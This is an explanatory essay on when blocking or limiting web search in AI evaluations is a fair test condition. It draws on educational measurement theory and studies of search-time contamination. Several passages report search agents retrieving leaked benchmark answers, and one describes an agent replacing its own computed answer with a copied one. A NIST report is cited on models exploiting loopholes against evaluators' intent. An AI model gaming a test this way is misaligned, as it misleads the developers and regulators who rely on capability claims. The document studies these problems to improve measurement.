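# Restricting search in AI evaluations: when it is a fair test condition and when it invalidates a capability claim

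## Capability claims, and where looking things up fits in

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, scores the results, and uses the score to support a claim about the system, such as that it can solve graduate-level physics problems or repair faults in software. Developers publish these claims when they release a model, and governments and companies rely on them when they decide what to permit or buy. Many AI systems can now search the web while they work, so the evaluator has to decide whether to let them. In some tests, a correct answer that the system looked up shows nothing about the ability being tested, but in others looking things up is a large part of that ability, and a test without search measures something else.

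### The three parts of a capability claim

A capability claim is a statement that a system can do a kind of task, to a stated standard, with stated resources. The standard defines what counts as success, such as a proof that an expert accepts, and how often the system must succeed, such as nine times in ten. The resources are what the system may use while it works, such as time, computing power, software tools and documents. "This model can do competition mathematics" specifies a task but no standard or resources, so two readers can interpret it differently without noticing that they disagree.

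In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined how existing evaluations work and arrived at a similar division. They separate the subject of the claim, the task, the criteria for a good answer, and what they call the operational context, which includes settings, auxiliary tools and the compute budget. Access to search belongs to the operational context, which they treat as part of the description of the system under test. This fits the common-sense view that a model with a search engine and the same model without one are different things to evaluate.

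*Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that evaluate AI. It asks evaluators to define the construct, meaning the ability a test is supposed to measure, before they run the test, because the definition limits the claims that the results can support. If the construct has several components, the guide recommends measuring them separately, or at least in a way that does not confuse one with another. Finding information and reasoning about it are two such components.

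Claims that a model lacks a capability need the same care. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes claims that a capability is absent from a model, partly present, or robustly present. A low score in a test without search may support the claim that the model lacks the capability when it cannot search, but is not enough on its own to support the claim that the model lacks it altogether.

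The same answer can support different capability claims, depending on the resources available. Suppose a mathematics student hands in a correct proof that every prime number which leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is the sum of two squares (13, for instance, is 4 plus 9). If she wrote it in an examination hall with no books, it is good evidence that she can prove theorems of that difficulty. If she wrote the same proof, word for word, in a library with textbooks on number theory, it shows that she can find a proof, recognise it as the right one and copy it accurately. Those are real skills, and for some jobs they are more useful, but her teacher can no longer tell from the proof whether she could have produced it herself.

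Some capabilities should be tested with search allowed. If an evaluation asks a model to survey the known proofs of a theorem and judge which of them extends to harder problems, it makes no sense to block search. A thin survey written from memory would be weak evidence of how well the model can do this kind of research.

### Derivation tasks and research tasks

The proof in the examination hall is a derivation task, meant to show that a person or system can work out a result from given premises and general knowledge. The survey is a research task, meant to show an ability to find, judge and combine existing work to answer a question or produce a result. The two differ in the purpose of the test, so the instruction "prove this theorem" can set either one.

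Evaluators often run search-equipped systems on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method) that other people designed for models without search. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) argues that these general capability benchmarks do not test search at all, even when the question writers used the web. The writers usually try to compose new questions, so that a model must reason its way to an answer it has not seen. The questions seldom require very recent or well-hidden information, and the scoring ignores how well the system searched. This last point matters most, because a test that marks only the final answer gives equal credit to a system that weighed ten sources and one that came across the answer key.

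Not every benchmark can be classed as testing either derivation or research. A quiz of plain facts tests recall, which is neither in the sense used here. More importantly, much real work combines the two. A programmer fixing a bug reads the documentation, checks whether others have reported the same error, and then works out why it occurs in this particular program. A mathematician searches for a known lemma and derives the remaining steps.

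Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, bring into the discussion of AI a distinction from educational testing that is useful for describing such mixtures. Some questions normally require every skill on a list, while others can be answered with any one of several skills. A literature survey is the first kind, because it takes both finding and judging. A textbook exercise written to test reasoning becomes the second kind when its solution is online and the system may search. The system can then reason its way to the answer or find it, and a correct answer alone does not show which it did.

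### Answering from memory and answering by search

A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, produces text one small fragment at a time. During training, its developer adjusts a very large number of internal values, called parameters, until the model is good at predicting how passages in an enormous collection of text continue. The parameters serve as the model's memory and hold whatever it keeps from that text, including facts, methods, turns of phrase and sometimes whole passages word for word. When a user asks a question and the model has no tools, it computes the answer from the words of the question and the parameters. It may write out intermediate steps first, but these also come from what it learned in training.

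A closed-book test removes all retrieval, leaving only memory and reasoning. It has the same weakness as a school exam taken without books. A student may have memorized a proof the night before, in which case her answer would look as though she had derived it, and taking away her books would not prevent this.

Retrieval means getting information from outside the model while it works, usually through web search or from a collection of documents. Systems that do this repeatedly and choose their own next step are called search agents, or deep research agents when they produce long answers from many sources. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent reasons about what it needs, takes an action, observes the result, and reasons again, until it gives its answer. With web search, there are two basic actions. The agent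 can send a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of links with short extracts, or it can open a page from the list and pull out the relevant information.

The record of a run can be written as a sequence:

H = {q, (τ₀, a₀, o₀), (τ₁, a₁, o₁), …, (τ_T, a_T)}

Here q is the question, τ is a stretch of reasoning, a is an action and o is the observation that follows. The final action, a_T, is the answer. Each new stretch of reasoning and each new action depends on everything before it, so a single page can decide the outcome. If observation o₃ contains the solution, the agent can see it at every later step, and a reader may not be able to tell from the final answer that the agent stopped working on the problem at that point.

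An evaluator who keeps a record of the agent's searches can see which queries it sent and which pages it opened. When the agent answers from memory, there is no similar record of which training text, if any, the answer relies on. Copying from the web is therefore much easier to detect than reciting from memory, even though in a derivation task both produce the same kind of false evidence that the agent can derive the answer.

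### Four ways to restrict search

Evaluators can do more than simply allow or forbid search. Four restrictions account for most of what they do in practice, and each is comparable to a limit on the student's use of the library.

| Restriction | What it means | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| Search ban | The system may retrieve nothing at all | The student works without the library |
| Blocklist | The system may not open certain listed sites or documents; everything else stays available | The librarian removes the books known to contain the proof |
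| Date limit | The system may retrieve only material published before a given day | The student may use only books printed before a given year |
| Fixed document collection | A frozen set of documents, the same for every system, replaces the live web | Every student gets the same shelf |

Han and colleagues applied three of these restrictions to search agents from Perplexity, whose service lets customers filter sources. To ban search, they left the list of permitted sites empty. Their blocklist excluded Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets, including copies of well-known tests with the answers attached. They set the date limit to the day before each test was published, assuming that no question should require anything that appeared later.

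Each restriction fails in its own way. A blocklist covers only the places the evaluator thought of, and the same questions may also appear on a personal blog or in a research paper that quotes them. A date limit depends on the pages being dated correctly. Perplexity's filter, for example, relies on the date information attached to the pages it indexes, so a page without that information can get through. A search ban avoids both problems, but it blocks more than the answer key. It also removes the manuals, reference tables and background literature that an honest worker would have consulted.

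A fixed document collection makes comparison easier because every system searches the same material, which does not change between tests. But its compilers decide what a system can find. If the collection is small and tidy, the agent may not have to sort good sources from bad, which is much of the work on the open web. Wang and colleagues recommend a related approach, an isolated sandbox in which an agent cannot retrieve test material or answer keys.

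### Two kinds of contamination

Training contamination occurs when the data a model learned from includes test questions or answers. Search-time contamination occurs when a system retrieves material derived from the test while taking it, typically a copy of the questions with answers. For the student, training contamination would be seeing the exam paper a week earlier, and search-time contamination would be finding it in the library during the exam.

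A search ban stops search-time contamination completely but has no effect on training contamination, which happened months earlier. To prevent training contamination, test authors keep questions private or insert a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers recognise the test and leave it out of their training data. This works only if everyone who redistributes the test also copies the string. A public copy that an agent retrieves today may also end up in a later model's training data.

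Papers define search-time contamination differently. Han and colleagues count a clue as contamination only if it comes from the evaluation set itself. Wang and colleagues distinguish three grades of severity. In the mildest, the search results point to the test, for instance by its name or a question number. In the middle grade, the agent retrieves a question's exact wording or specific context without the answer, and in the most severe, it retrieves the question and the correct answer together. Their middle grade includes the original article on which a question was based, even though the test derives from that article rather than the reverse. For a derivation task, this difference hardly matters, because the article may reveal the answer either way. In a research task, however, finding the original article may be exactly what the evaluator hoped to see, and calling it contamination would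 penalise success. Han and colleagues' narrower definition is therefore safer when a discussion covers both kinds of task.

US government evaluators use a broader term, solution contamination. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies the term when a model gets access to information that improperly reveals the solution. Examples include a published walkthrough of a security exercise, or a later version of a program in which the fault has already been fixed. NIST's evaluators judge what is improper by the evaluator's intent. A measurement's validity depends on whether the solution went against that intent, which is a separate question from whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. An agent can therefore follow every instruction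 and still produce a result that doesn't measure the ability under test.

### Two errors

An evaluator can wrongly credit a system with reasoning when it copied the answer, or wrongly deny it an ability because the test took away something the claim includes. Roughly, a restriction is fair when it prevents copying and leaves in place everything the claim allows.

Jo and Wilson present a model from educational testing in which a test-taker who has the skills a question requires answers it correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A test-taker who lacks those skills answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a guess, which includes reaching the answer by a shortcut. If the answer to a derivation task is easy to find online, g rises towards 1 when search is allowed, and systems that can reason score about the same as systems that cannot. Banning search on a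 research task that nobody could complete without sources makes s rise towards 1, so good and bad researchers both fail. In both cases, the score no longer separates those who have the ability from those who do not.

Adding more questions does not correct the error caused by a badly chosen restriction. Slips and lucky guesses tend to even out over many questions, but the restriction pushes all the affected answers in the same direction. The error may also affect some systems in a comparison more than others. NIST points out that when some models exploit a loophole and others follow the intent of the instructions, the ranking in effect penalises those that followed it.

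Whether overstating or understating a model's capability is the more serious error depends on the purpose of the evaluation. For a laboratory announcing a new level of mathematical reasoning, the main risk is that the model copied its answers. An evaluator judging whether a model could help with a cyberattack should worry more that a test without web access may understate the risk, since a real attacker can use the web. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns against underestimating what a model can do, and it also advises evaluators to disable internet access "where not essential". These recommendations are compatible if "essential" means essential to the claim being tested. Evaluators can then disable access when testing whether a model can work out a proof unaided, but they need to keep it when testing what the model could do for an attacker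 with an ordinary internet connection.

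## What measurement theory says about taking a resource away

Educational testers had to decide what test-takers may use long before AI evaluators did. A calculator, a dictionary, extra time or an adult who reads the questions aloud can make one measurement valid and another invalid. The theory testers developed to distinguish these cases also applies to search, and it provides a rule for what a result proves when a test allows more or fewer resources than the claim covers.

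### Two ways a score can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is good evidence about the construct. Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning people give to a test's scores, not of the test itself. For example, scores on a closed-book mathematics test can be good evidence that a model proves theorems unaided but poor evidence that it could assist a research mathematician.

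Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, names two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test omits important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ for reasons outside that ability. For example, a test of subject knowledge written in difficult prose gives poor readers a lower score than their knowledge deserves, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test or a musician has practised the piece set for sight-reading.

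In these terms, search makes a derivation task irrelevantly easy when the solution is online, and a search ban makes a literature survey underrepresent the ability it is meant to measure. A ban can also add irrelevant difficulty to a derivation task, for example when a physics problem depends on the density of an uncommon alloy and the question doesn't give it. A model that understands the physics but doesn't remember the density will fail, and the failure is weak evidence about its reasoning. The evaluator should include the density in the question, which is a much smaller change than allowing search of the whole web.

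### Skills a test targets and skills it merely requires

Messick calls deciding what counts as irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet American mathematics teachers have included it in a broader ability that they call mathematical power. Evidence-centred design, a method of test construction, requires designers to make this decision explicitly before anyone writes a question. *Conditional Inferences Related to Focal and Additional Knowledge, Skills, and Abilities* (Mislevy, Haertel and colleagues, 2013) describes an assessment as an argument from imperfect evidence. The argument moves from data to a claim about what a person knows or can do. A general principle, the warrant, justifies that step, and alternative explanations can defeat it. The data include the situation as well as the answer, so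 the student's proof is different evidence in the examination hall than in the library.

*Articulating Validation Arguments*, a chapter in a 2004 report by the US National Research Council, applies the method to the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a representative sample of American pupils. The chapter separates target skills, which the test sets out to measure, from ancillary skills, which pupils need in order to show the target skills. The target skills in NAEP mathematics include reasoning, mathematical vocabulary and computation. Ancillary skills include reading the question, knowing its everyday words, seeing the page and hearing the instructions.

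When an aid supplies an ancillary skill, one that a test requires but isn't meant to measure, lacking that skill can no longer explain a failure. But if the aid supplies a target skill, which the test is meant to measure, a success may be due to the aid. The same aid can have either effect, depending on the question. NAEP allows a calculator for about a third of its mathematics assessment and forbids it for the rest, because computation is a target skill for some questions and an ancillary one for others.

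AI benchmarks have the same problem with calculators. GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems, is intended to test informal reasoning. Arithmetic slips can lower a model's score even when its reasoning is right, so the benchmark's creators gave their own model a calculator. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, recommend building the aid into the benchmark itself, for example by letting the model answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. Otherwise two laboratories may report different scores only because one supplied a calculator.

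Search is harder to classify than a calculator because it can supply almost anything. In a derivation task, it may supply a missing constant, which is ancillary to the skill being tested, or the finished derivation, which is the target. In a research task, searching is part of the target.

### Reading the questions aloud

A pupil who reasons well with numbers but reads slowly and inaccurately takes a mathematics test made up of word problems and gets most of them wrong. Her teacher could conclude either that she cannot do the mathematics or that she could not read the questions. If an adult reads the questions aloud and she still gets them wrong, reading is much less likely to be the explanation. If she now gets them right, she used her own reasoning, because the adult supplied only the words on the page.

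The following week she takes a reading test, and the same adult reads the passage and questions aloud. She answers well, but her teacher cannot tell whether she can read, because she only had to listen.

That verdict assumes that decoding, or turning print into words, is part of what the test measures. Mislevy and colleagues point out that if the purpose is only to see whether a pupil can draw inferences from a passage, a human reader or synthesized speech is acceptable. If the purpose includes decoding, large print is still fair, but reading the passage aloud is not. The National Research Council's chapter could not settle whether reading aloud was appropriate for NAEP, because NAEP's reading framework does not specify whether decoding is part of the target. Tindal (2025) explains in *Rethinking "Standardization" for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access* that the professional standards for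 testing call a change an accommodation if scores remain comparable, and a modification if the test then measures only part of the construct.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation* (Buzick and Stone, 2014) combined 19 studies of reading test material aloud to pupils. For pupils with disabilities, this raised scores on reading tests by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 71st. On mathematics tests, the average gain was 0.13 standard deviations for pupils with disabilities and, in the figures that Tindal quotes, 0.08 for pupils without them.

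Reading aloud raised scores most in reading, the subject where it is most likely to replace the skill being tested. This fits the argument from construct validity but does not prove it, because removing a serious obstacle could also produce a large gain. To separate the two explanations, researchers often look for a differential boost, a larger gain among pupils who need the aid than among those who do not. Buzick and Stone found that reading aloud raised reading scores in both groups, but more for pupils with disabilities, and they found no evidence of a differential boost in mathematics. Judged by score gains alone, the aid looks better justified in reading than in mathematics, the reverse of what the two classroom cases suggest. Score gains show who benefits from an aid, but whether the aid removes an obstacle or does the task for the pupil depends on which skills the test targets.

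If a model's score rises by twenty points when an evaluator turns on web search, the model may have looked up background facts it lacked, or it may have copied answers. The evaluator can't tell which from the size of the rise.

How a resource is delivered can also affect scores. Tindal also reports a 2014 analysis by Li, covering 23 studies, in which reading aloud produced a clear benefit in mathematics only when a person did the reading. With a computer or a recording, the gain was small for pupils with disabilities and close to zero for the others. Li notes that human delivery cannot be fully standardized. A helpful adult might, for example, stress the word that matters. The labels "with reading aloud" and "with search" therefore each cover several test conditions.

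### When the books are open

Using a textbook in an examination is a closer parallel to web search. *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) screened 4,192 studies and kept 37, of which 30 reported on performance. The performance results favoured closed-book examinations, particularly where students had prepared more for them. Students also seemed to take longer over open-book papers. Durning and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not justify using either format exclusively.

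Part of this result has no direct counterpart in AI, because a student who expects to have the book may study less, whereas a model's training does not change when an evaluator switches search on. The time spent looking things up does have a counterpart, since a search agent has a limited budget of steps and text, and every page it reads uses some of it. The review is a reason not to assume that an added resource always raises scores, though it does not show that books make a given student worse.

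### A rule for unequal resources

A score records performance, which is what a system did on one occasion under one set of conditions, while a capability claim is about what the system can do under the conditions the claim names. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers often report performance as though it were capability. When the test conditions differ from the claim's conditions only in resources, we can say exactly which inferences from score to capability still hold.

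Suppose the claim is that a system can do a task to a given standard with resources R, and the test keeps the same task and standard but gives the system resources R′.

| Resources in the test | If the system succeeds | If the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| R′ equals R | Supports the claim | Counts against the claim |
| R′ is smaller than R | Supports the claim, if an extra resource never hurts | Does not refute the claim: the system may have needed what was missing |
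| R′ is larger than R | Does not support the claim: the extra resource may have done the work | Counts against the claim, if an extra resource never hurts |
| Each has something the other lacks | Settles nothing alone | Settles nothing alone |

Two of these inferences depend on the assumption that an extra resource never hurts. If A(X) means "the system can do the task with resources X", the assumption is that A(X) implies A(Y) whenever Y contains everything in X. A success in the test establishes A(R′), so if R contains R′, A(R) follows. For example, a student who proves a theorem in a bare examination hall could also have proved it in a library. A failure establishes that A(R′) is false. If R′ contains R, A(R) must also be false, because A(R) would imply A(R′). A student who can't prove the theorem in the library would also have failed in the examination hall.

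The assumption is plausible for a person, who can ignore an unhelpful book. It is less safe for a search agent, which may follow a misleading page or use up its budget browsing. On some tests of search ability, scores have been lower with search than without it. When the assumption is false, the inferences that depend on it are not justified. The warnings in the table still hold because they do not depend on it. Failure with fewer resources does not refute the claim, and success with more does not support it.

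Real tests are noisy, so a result supports a claim only to some degree. A success is strong evidence of an ability if systems that have it succeed far more often than systems that lack it, and the ratio of the two rates measures how strong. In an invented example of the slips and guesses in Jo and Wilson's model, capable systems with the right resources succeed 90% of the time and incapable ones 5%. A success is then 18 times as likely from a capable system, and a failure 9.5 times as likely from an incapable one. If the evaluator allows search on a derivation task whose answer is online, the rates might rise to 99% and 90%. A success would then be only 1.1 times as likely from a capable system, which makes it almost worthless as evidence, while a failure would still be 10 times as likely from an incapable one. If the evaluator removes something essential, the rates might fall to 6% and 1%.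 A success would still be 6 times as likely from a capable system, but a failure would be only 1.05 times as likely from an incapable one.

The requirement is reversed for a claim that a system *cannot* do something. Failing a test is good evidence for that claim only if the test gave the system at least the resources the claim assumes it has.

The rule also requires the task to stay the same when the resource is removed. A student proving a theorem has the same task without a calculator, but a student asked to find the best sources has a different task without the library. Even a perfect answer from memory would not show that she can search.

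### The rule applied to search

Each of the usual restrictions on search gives a different R′, and whether that R′ matches R depends on the claim. In the table below, "derives" is the claim that a derivation task tests, so R excludes any source that contains the result. "Finds" is the claim that a research task tests, so R includes the literature but not the test's own answer key. "Produces something new" means reaching a result that nobody has published, with all existing work available.

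| Restriction | Claim: derives | Claim: finds | Claim: produces something new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ban | Fair, if the question supplies any unusual facts it depends on | Changes the task; a correct answer shows memory, and failure shows little | Stricter than the claim; failure refutes nothing, and success still needs a check for earlier publication |
| Blocklist | Too generous wherever another copy of the result stays open | Close to R, if the list covers the answer key and little else | Seldom needed, since a copied result is not new |
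| Date limit | Fair for results published after the limit, if training also ended before they appeared | Fair for questions about the literature up to that day | Can test whether a result would have been new on that day, if training ended by then |
| Fixed document collection | Fair, if the compilers left the result out | Tests judging and combining; tests finding only within the collection | Stricter than the claim; a result absent from the collection may still exist elsewhere |

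No restriction is right for all three claims. A search ban is the most natural choice for testing derivation but the worst for testing finding. A blocklist suits a test of finding because it removes pages that contain the answer and leaves the rest of the web to search. In a derivation task, though, if the blocklist misses even one copy of the answer, a success doesn't show whether the model derived it or found it.

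Claims of novelty need a different main safeguard, a thorough literature search after the system has finished. A system that copies a published theorem has not produced a new one, whatever it had access to. Banning the system from searching does not replace this check, and it makes accidental rediscovery more likely because the system cannot find out what others have already done.

### Three objections

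One objection is that memory is a kind of retrieval. A model that recalls a proof from its training data is copying it just as much as a model that finds it on a website, so a search ban only changes where the model copies from.

The premise is right, and the rule can accommodate it. For a derivation claim, R includes the general knowledge in the model's memory but not the result itself. A model that has memorized the proof therefore has more than R even when search is off, and its success does not support the claim. Bean and colleagues write that when researchers disagree about what reasoning is, it helps to specify what it is not, such as repeating memorized answers. They add that remembering part of an answer, or closely related material, can also undermine a result. Besides banning search, then, an evaluator testing derivation needs questions whose answers the model is unlikely to have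 seen. Bean and colleagues report that scores dropped significantly when researchers gave models new questions similar to those in GSM8K, which suggests that memory had inflated the original scores.

Banning search still serves a purpose, because search can reach any solution that is online today, while memory holds only what the model retained from its training data. Some use of memory is also legitimate. A mathematician has to remember what a prime number is to prove a theorem about primes. Half-remembered lemmas and standard tricks fall somewhere between recalling a definition and recalling the whole proof, so the evaluator has to decide how much of this counts as general knowledge.

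A more practical objection is that people work with books, colleagues and the internet, so only performance with everything allowed is worth measuring. Medical educators have had the same argument. In *If access to Google is universal, should exams be open-"book"?*, Sherbino asks whether an exam that tests recall is better than one that requires students to appraise and apply information from many sources.

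For some claims the objection is correct. Messick accepts that reading skill is a relevant source of differences in scores if the only aim is to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who wants to know how useful a model will be to an engineer with a browser should give the model a browser. But people also want to know how a system will do on unsolved problems, and a high open-web score on old problems is a poor predictor of that, because the published solutions that helped on the old problems will not exist for the new ones.

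The evaluator could instead set new problems and leave search on. When new problems are available, this is often the best design, because working conditions stay realistic and a search won't turn up the answers. However, new problems are expensive to write, and they lose this advantage once someone posts the solutions. With older problems, the evaluator has to restrict search or accept a weaker conclusion.

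Keeping two versions of a test can also make sense. Cambridge's international school examination in English literature has an open-book form, in which candidates have a clean copy of the text, and a closed-book form. *Comparing open-book and closed-book exams in international literature in English assessments* (2025) notes that the essay questions, time limits and assessment objectives are the same in both. Testing an AI system in both ways would support two separate claims, one about its performance with the resource and one about its performance without it.

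The last objection is that if R depends on the claim, a dishonest evaluator can wait for the score and then choose a claim that suits it. For example, a developer whose model fails a closed-book test can say it was interested in research with tools all along, or can call it a demonstration of search skill if the model copies a solution.

The rule doesn't prevent this, because it only relates a claim to a test. Mislevy and colleagues state that which skills are relevant depends on intention and purpose, and cannot be determined from the standard form of a task. Their remedy is to define the construct and the acceptable variations before designing the assessment. An AI evaluator can similarly write down R, R′ and what would count as success before the first run, and publish this with the score.

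Honesty sometimes requires changing a claim after a test. If the logs show that a model found its answers online, the evaluator should replace "it can reason at graduate level" with "it answered 80% of the questions with web access", which describes what happened in that test. Claiming a general ability to find answers requires a test designed to measure that ability, with questions that the evaluator did not choose after seeing the result.

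### How often benchmark authors define the ability

An evaluator can state R in advance only if they know what ability the test targets. Bean and colleagues checked how often the creators of language-model benchmarks state that ability. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, filtered them using keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts review the remaining 445 benchmark papers.

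Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% had a definition of what they were meant to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about four benchmarks in ten had a stated and widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) had any evidence that they were valid measures.

These percentages depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. One expert did the main coding of each paper. Two people reviewed each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also excluded benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. Still, more than a fifth of the papers gave no definition, and for those benchmarks the choice between banning and allowing search has no agreed basis.

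A label such as "reasoning" or "knowledge" is not a reliable substitute for a definition. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of which tested capabilities. Two reasoning benchmarks often ranked the models about as similarly as a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. The two reasoning benchmarks should have agreed more closely if the labels picked out distinct abilities. One possible reason they did not is that models strong in one area tend to be strong in others, so the finding does not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same. But it does mean that an evaluator who adopts someone else's "reasoning" benchmark should read the questions and work out what they require before deciding whether the model may search.

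## Experiments that switch web search on, off and partly off

An evaluator can judge whether search would help with a benchmark by reading its questions, or by running the same system on them with search on, off and restricted and comparing the scores. Two studies have run this comparison in detail. Both found search agents copying published answers, and they report enough figures to estimate how much the copying added to scores, compared with everything else the agents found online.

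### Five conditions on the same questions

Han and colleagues, of the data company Scale AI, tested three of Perplexity's search agents in May and June 2025: Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research. They used three benchmarks designed for models without search. *Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 very hard questions written by experts in dozens of subjects. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), its organisers accepted only "non-searchable" questions because they did not want a model to pass with a simple web search. SimpleQA contains questions with short factual answers. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions that its creators call "Google-proof".

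Each agent answered the questions under five conditions, and each condition is informative only in comparison with another.

| Condition | What the agent may open | Compare with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The whole web | No search | Everything retrieval adds, including copied answers |
| No search | Nothing | (baseline) | Shows what memory and reasoning achieve alone |
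| Hugging Face blocked | The web except Hugging Face | Default | What that one site contributes |
| Only Hugging Face | Hugging Face and nothing else | No search | The most that site is likely to add |
| Date limit | Pages from before the benchmark's release | Default | What later pages add, including copies and discussions of the test |

Search sharply raised Sonar Deep Research's score on two of the benchmarks, roughly tripling it on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubling it on SimpleQA. The gain on SimpleQA is unsurprising, since facts can be looked up. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is more surprising, because its organisers had tried to exclude questions that a search could answer. However, an agent that sends many queries and reads the results can answer questions that one simple query can't.

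On GPQA, scores differed little across the five conditions, and the differences were within the error bars. Search therefore gives little advantage on this test, at least to these agents. The result doesn't show whether they reasoned their way to the answers or remembered them.

Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA modestly, far less than turning search off did. The date limit also lowered scores, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam, but they stayed well above those without search. Much of what the agents used was therefore already online before the benchmarks came out. Those older pages can't be copies of the finished test, although some may be sources the experts used to write their questions.

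The date comparison is only a rough guide, because Perplexity's filter can misclassify undated pages. If it lets a recent page through, the agent may still find a copy of the test, and the comparison understates the effect of later pages. If it removes an old page, the agent loses legitimate material, and the comparison overstates that effect.

### How often the agents found the answers

To count copied answers, Han and colleagues logged every web address the agents retrieved. They marked a question as contaminated if an address belonged to Hugging Face and contained the benchmark's name, such as "hle". The share of contaminated questions on Humanity's Last Exam was almost the same for all three agents, between 3.36% and 3.44%. It was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA.

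The official copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA on Hugging Face are behind an access gate. Third parties had re-uploaded the questions and answers without the gate, and some had removed the canary string meant to keep the test out of training data. In one log, Sonar Deep Research calculated an answer, then found a different one in an ungated copy and gave the one it found instead of its own.

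On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got every contaminated question right, about 7 points above their accuracy on the rest. That difference was not statistically significant, because there were only about 50 of these questions per agent and the scores were already close to the maximum. For Sonar Deep Research, the difference was 1.3 points. On GPQA, accuracy was no higher on the contaminated questions, and in some cases slightly lower.

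These gaps compare different questions, and the contaminated ones may have been easier. Han and colleagues therefore reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by about 15%, according to their summary of the study. This drop is better evidence of copying than the gap between groups. The rerun also showed a drop in accuracy for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that the group comparison had not shown.

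The 3% rate is specific to Perplexity's agents in mid-2025. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspect that those companies' retrieval tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

**A rough calculation.** Han and colleagues do not work out how many points the leaked answers added to the whole score, but their figures allow an estimate. For Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam:

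3.4% of questions × 20-point gap ≈ 0.7 points

Using the 15% fall from the repeat run instead gives about 0.5 points. Search as a whole added far more. If search triples a score, it accounts for two-thirds of the final figure, so an agent that went from 7% to 21% (invented numbers) would have gained 14 points from search. Leaks on Hugging Face would then explain about a twentieth of that gain. Leaks with the same 20-point advantage could explain all of it only if the agent had found leaked answers to 70% of the questions.

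A leak of 0.7 points can still matter in a ranking. Han and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 beat its smaller o4-mini by only 2.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

### Three grades of leakage in medical tests

A web address is weak evidence of what an agent read. A page at a flagged address may contain the questions but not the answers, and a check for Hugging Face addresses would miss answers posted on a forum or revision site. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues addressed both problems by examining the content of the retrieved pages. They graded leakage by severity as benchmark metadata leakage, question-context leakage or explicit answer leakage, and built a separate detector for each grade.

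| Grade | What the agent retrieved | How the detector works | Accuracy when people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Search results that point to a test | Looks for patterns in web addresses | Not checked |
| Question context | The question's wording or specific context, without the answer | Measures the longest stretch of text that page and question share, as a fraction of the question's length | Not checked |
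| Explicit answer | The question together with its correct answer | A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and must find the exact question paired with the answer | About 95% to 100% precision; 83% recall |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags. The precision figures come from two benchmarks, but the recall figure comes from only one, where people labelled the first 160 questions. The detector flagged only ten explicit leaks on that whole benchmark, so the 83% recall is based on at most twelve real cases.

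The metadata detector is much broader. Its patterns match every page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and any address containing the words "question", "quiz" or "test", so a page about a blood test would seem to match. This may be why it flagged about three-quarters of the questions on one benchmark and nearly half on another.

Wang and colleagues used 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. MedQA comes from the US medical licensing examination, MedMCQA from Indian postgraduate entrance examinations, and MedXpertQA, which has ten options per question, from licensing and specialist board examinations. Medbullets contains practice questions for the later stages of the US examination. The other two are the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and HLE-149, which contains 149 carefully checked biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The team removed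 the shorter half of the questions from MMLU and MedMCQA because short questions are more likely to need only recall.

Most of the runs used Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent that shows its queries, the pages it opens and its reasoning. This let the team compare its answer just before a leak with its answer at the next step. On MedQA, the agent had the right answer at 8% of steps where an explicit leak occurred and at 90% of the steps immediately after. On MedMCQA, the figures were 19% and 79%. The low starting figures partly reflect the scoring, which counts a step with no answer yet as wrong. Some websites listed the answer options in a different order, which misled the agent for a step or two before it corrected itself.

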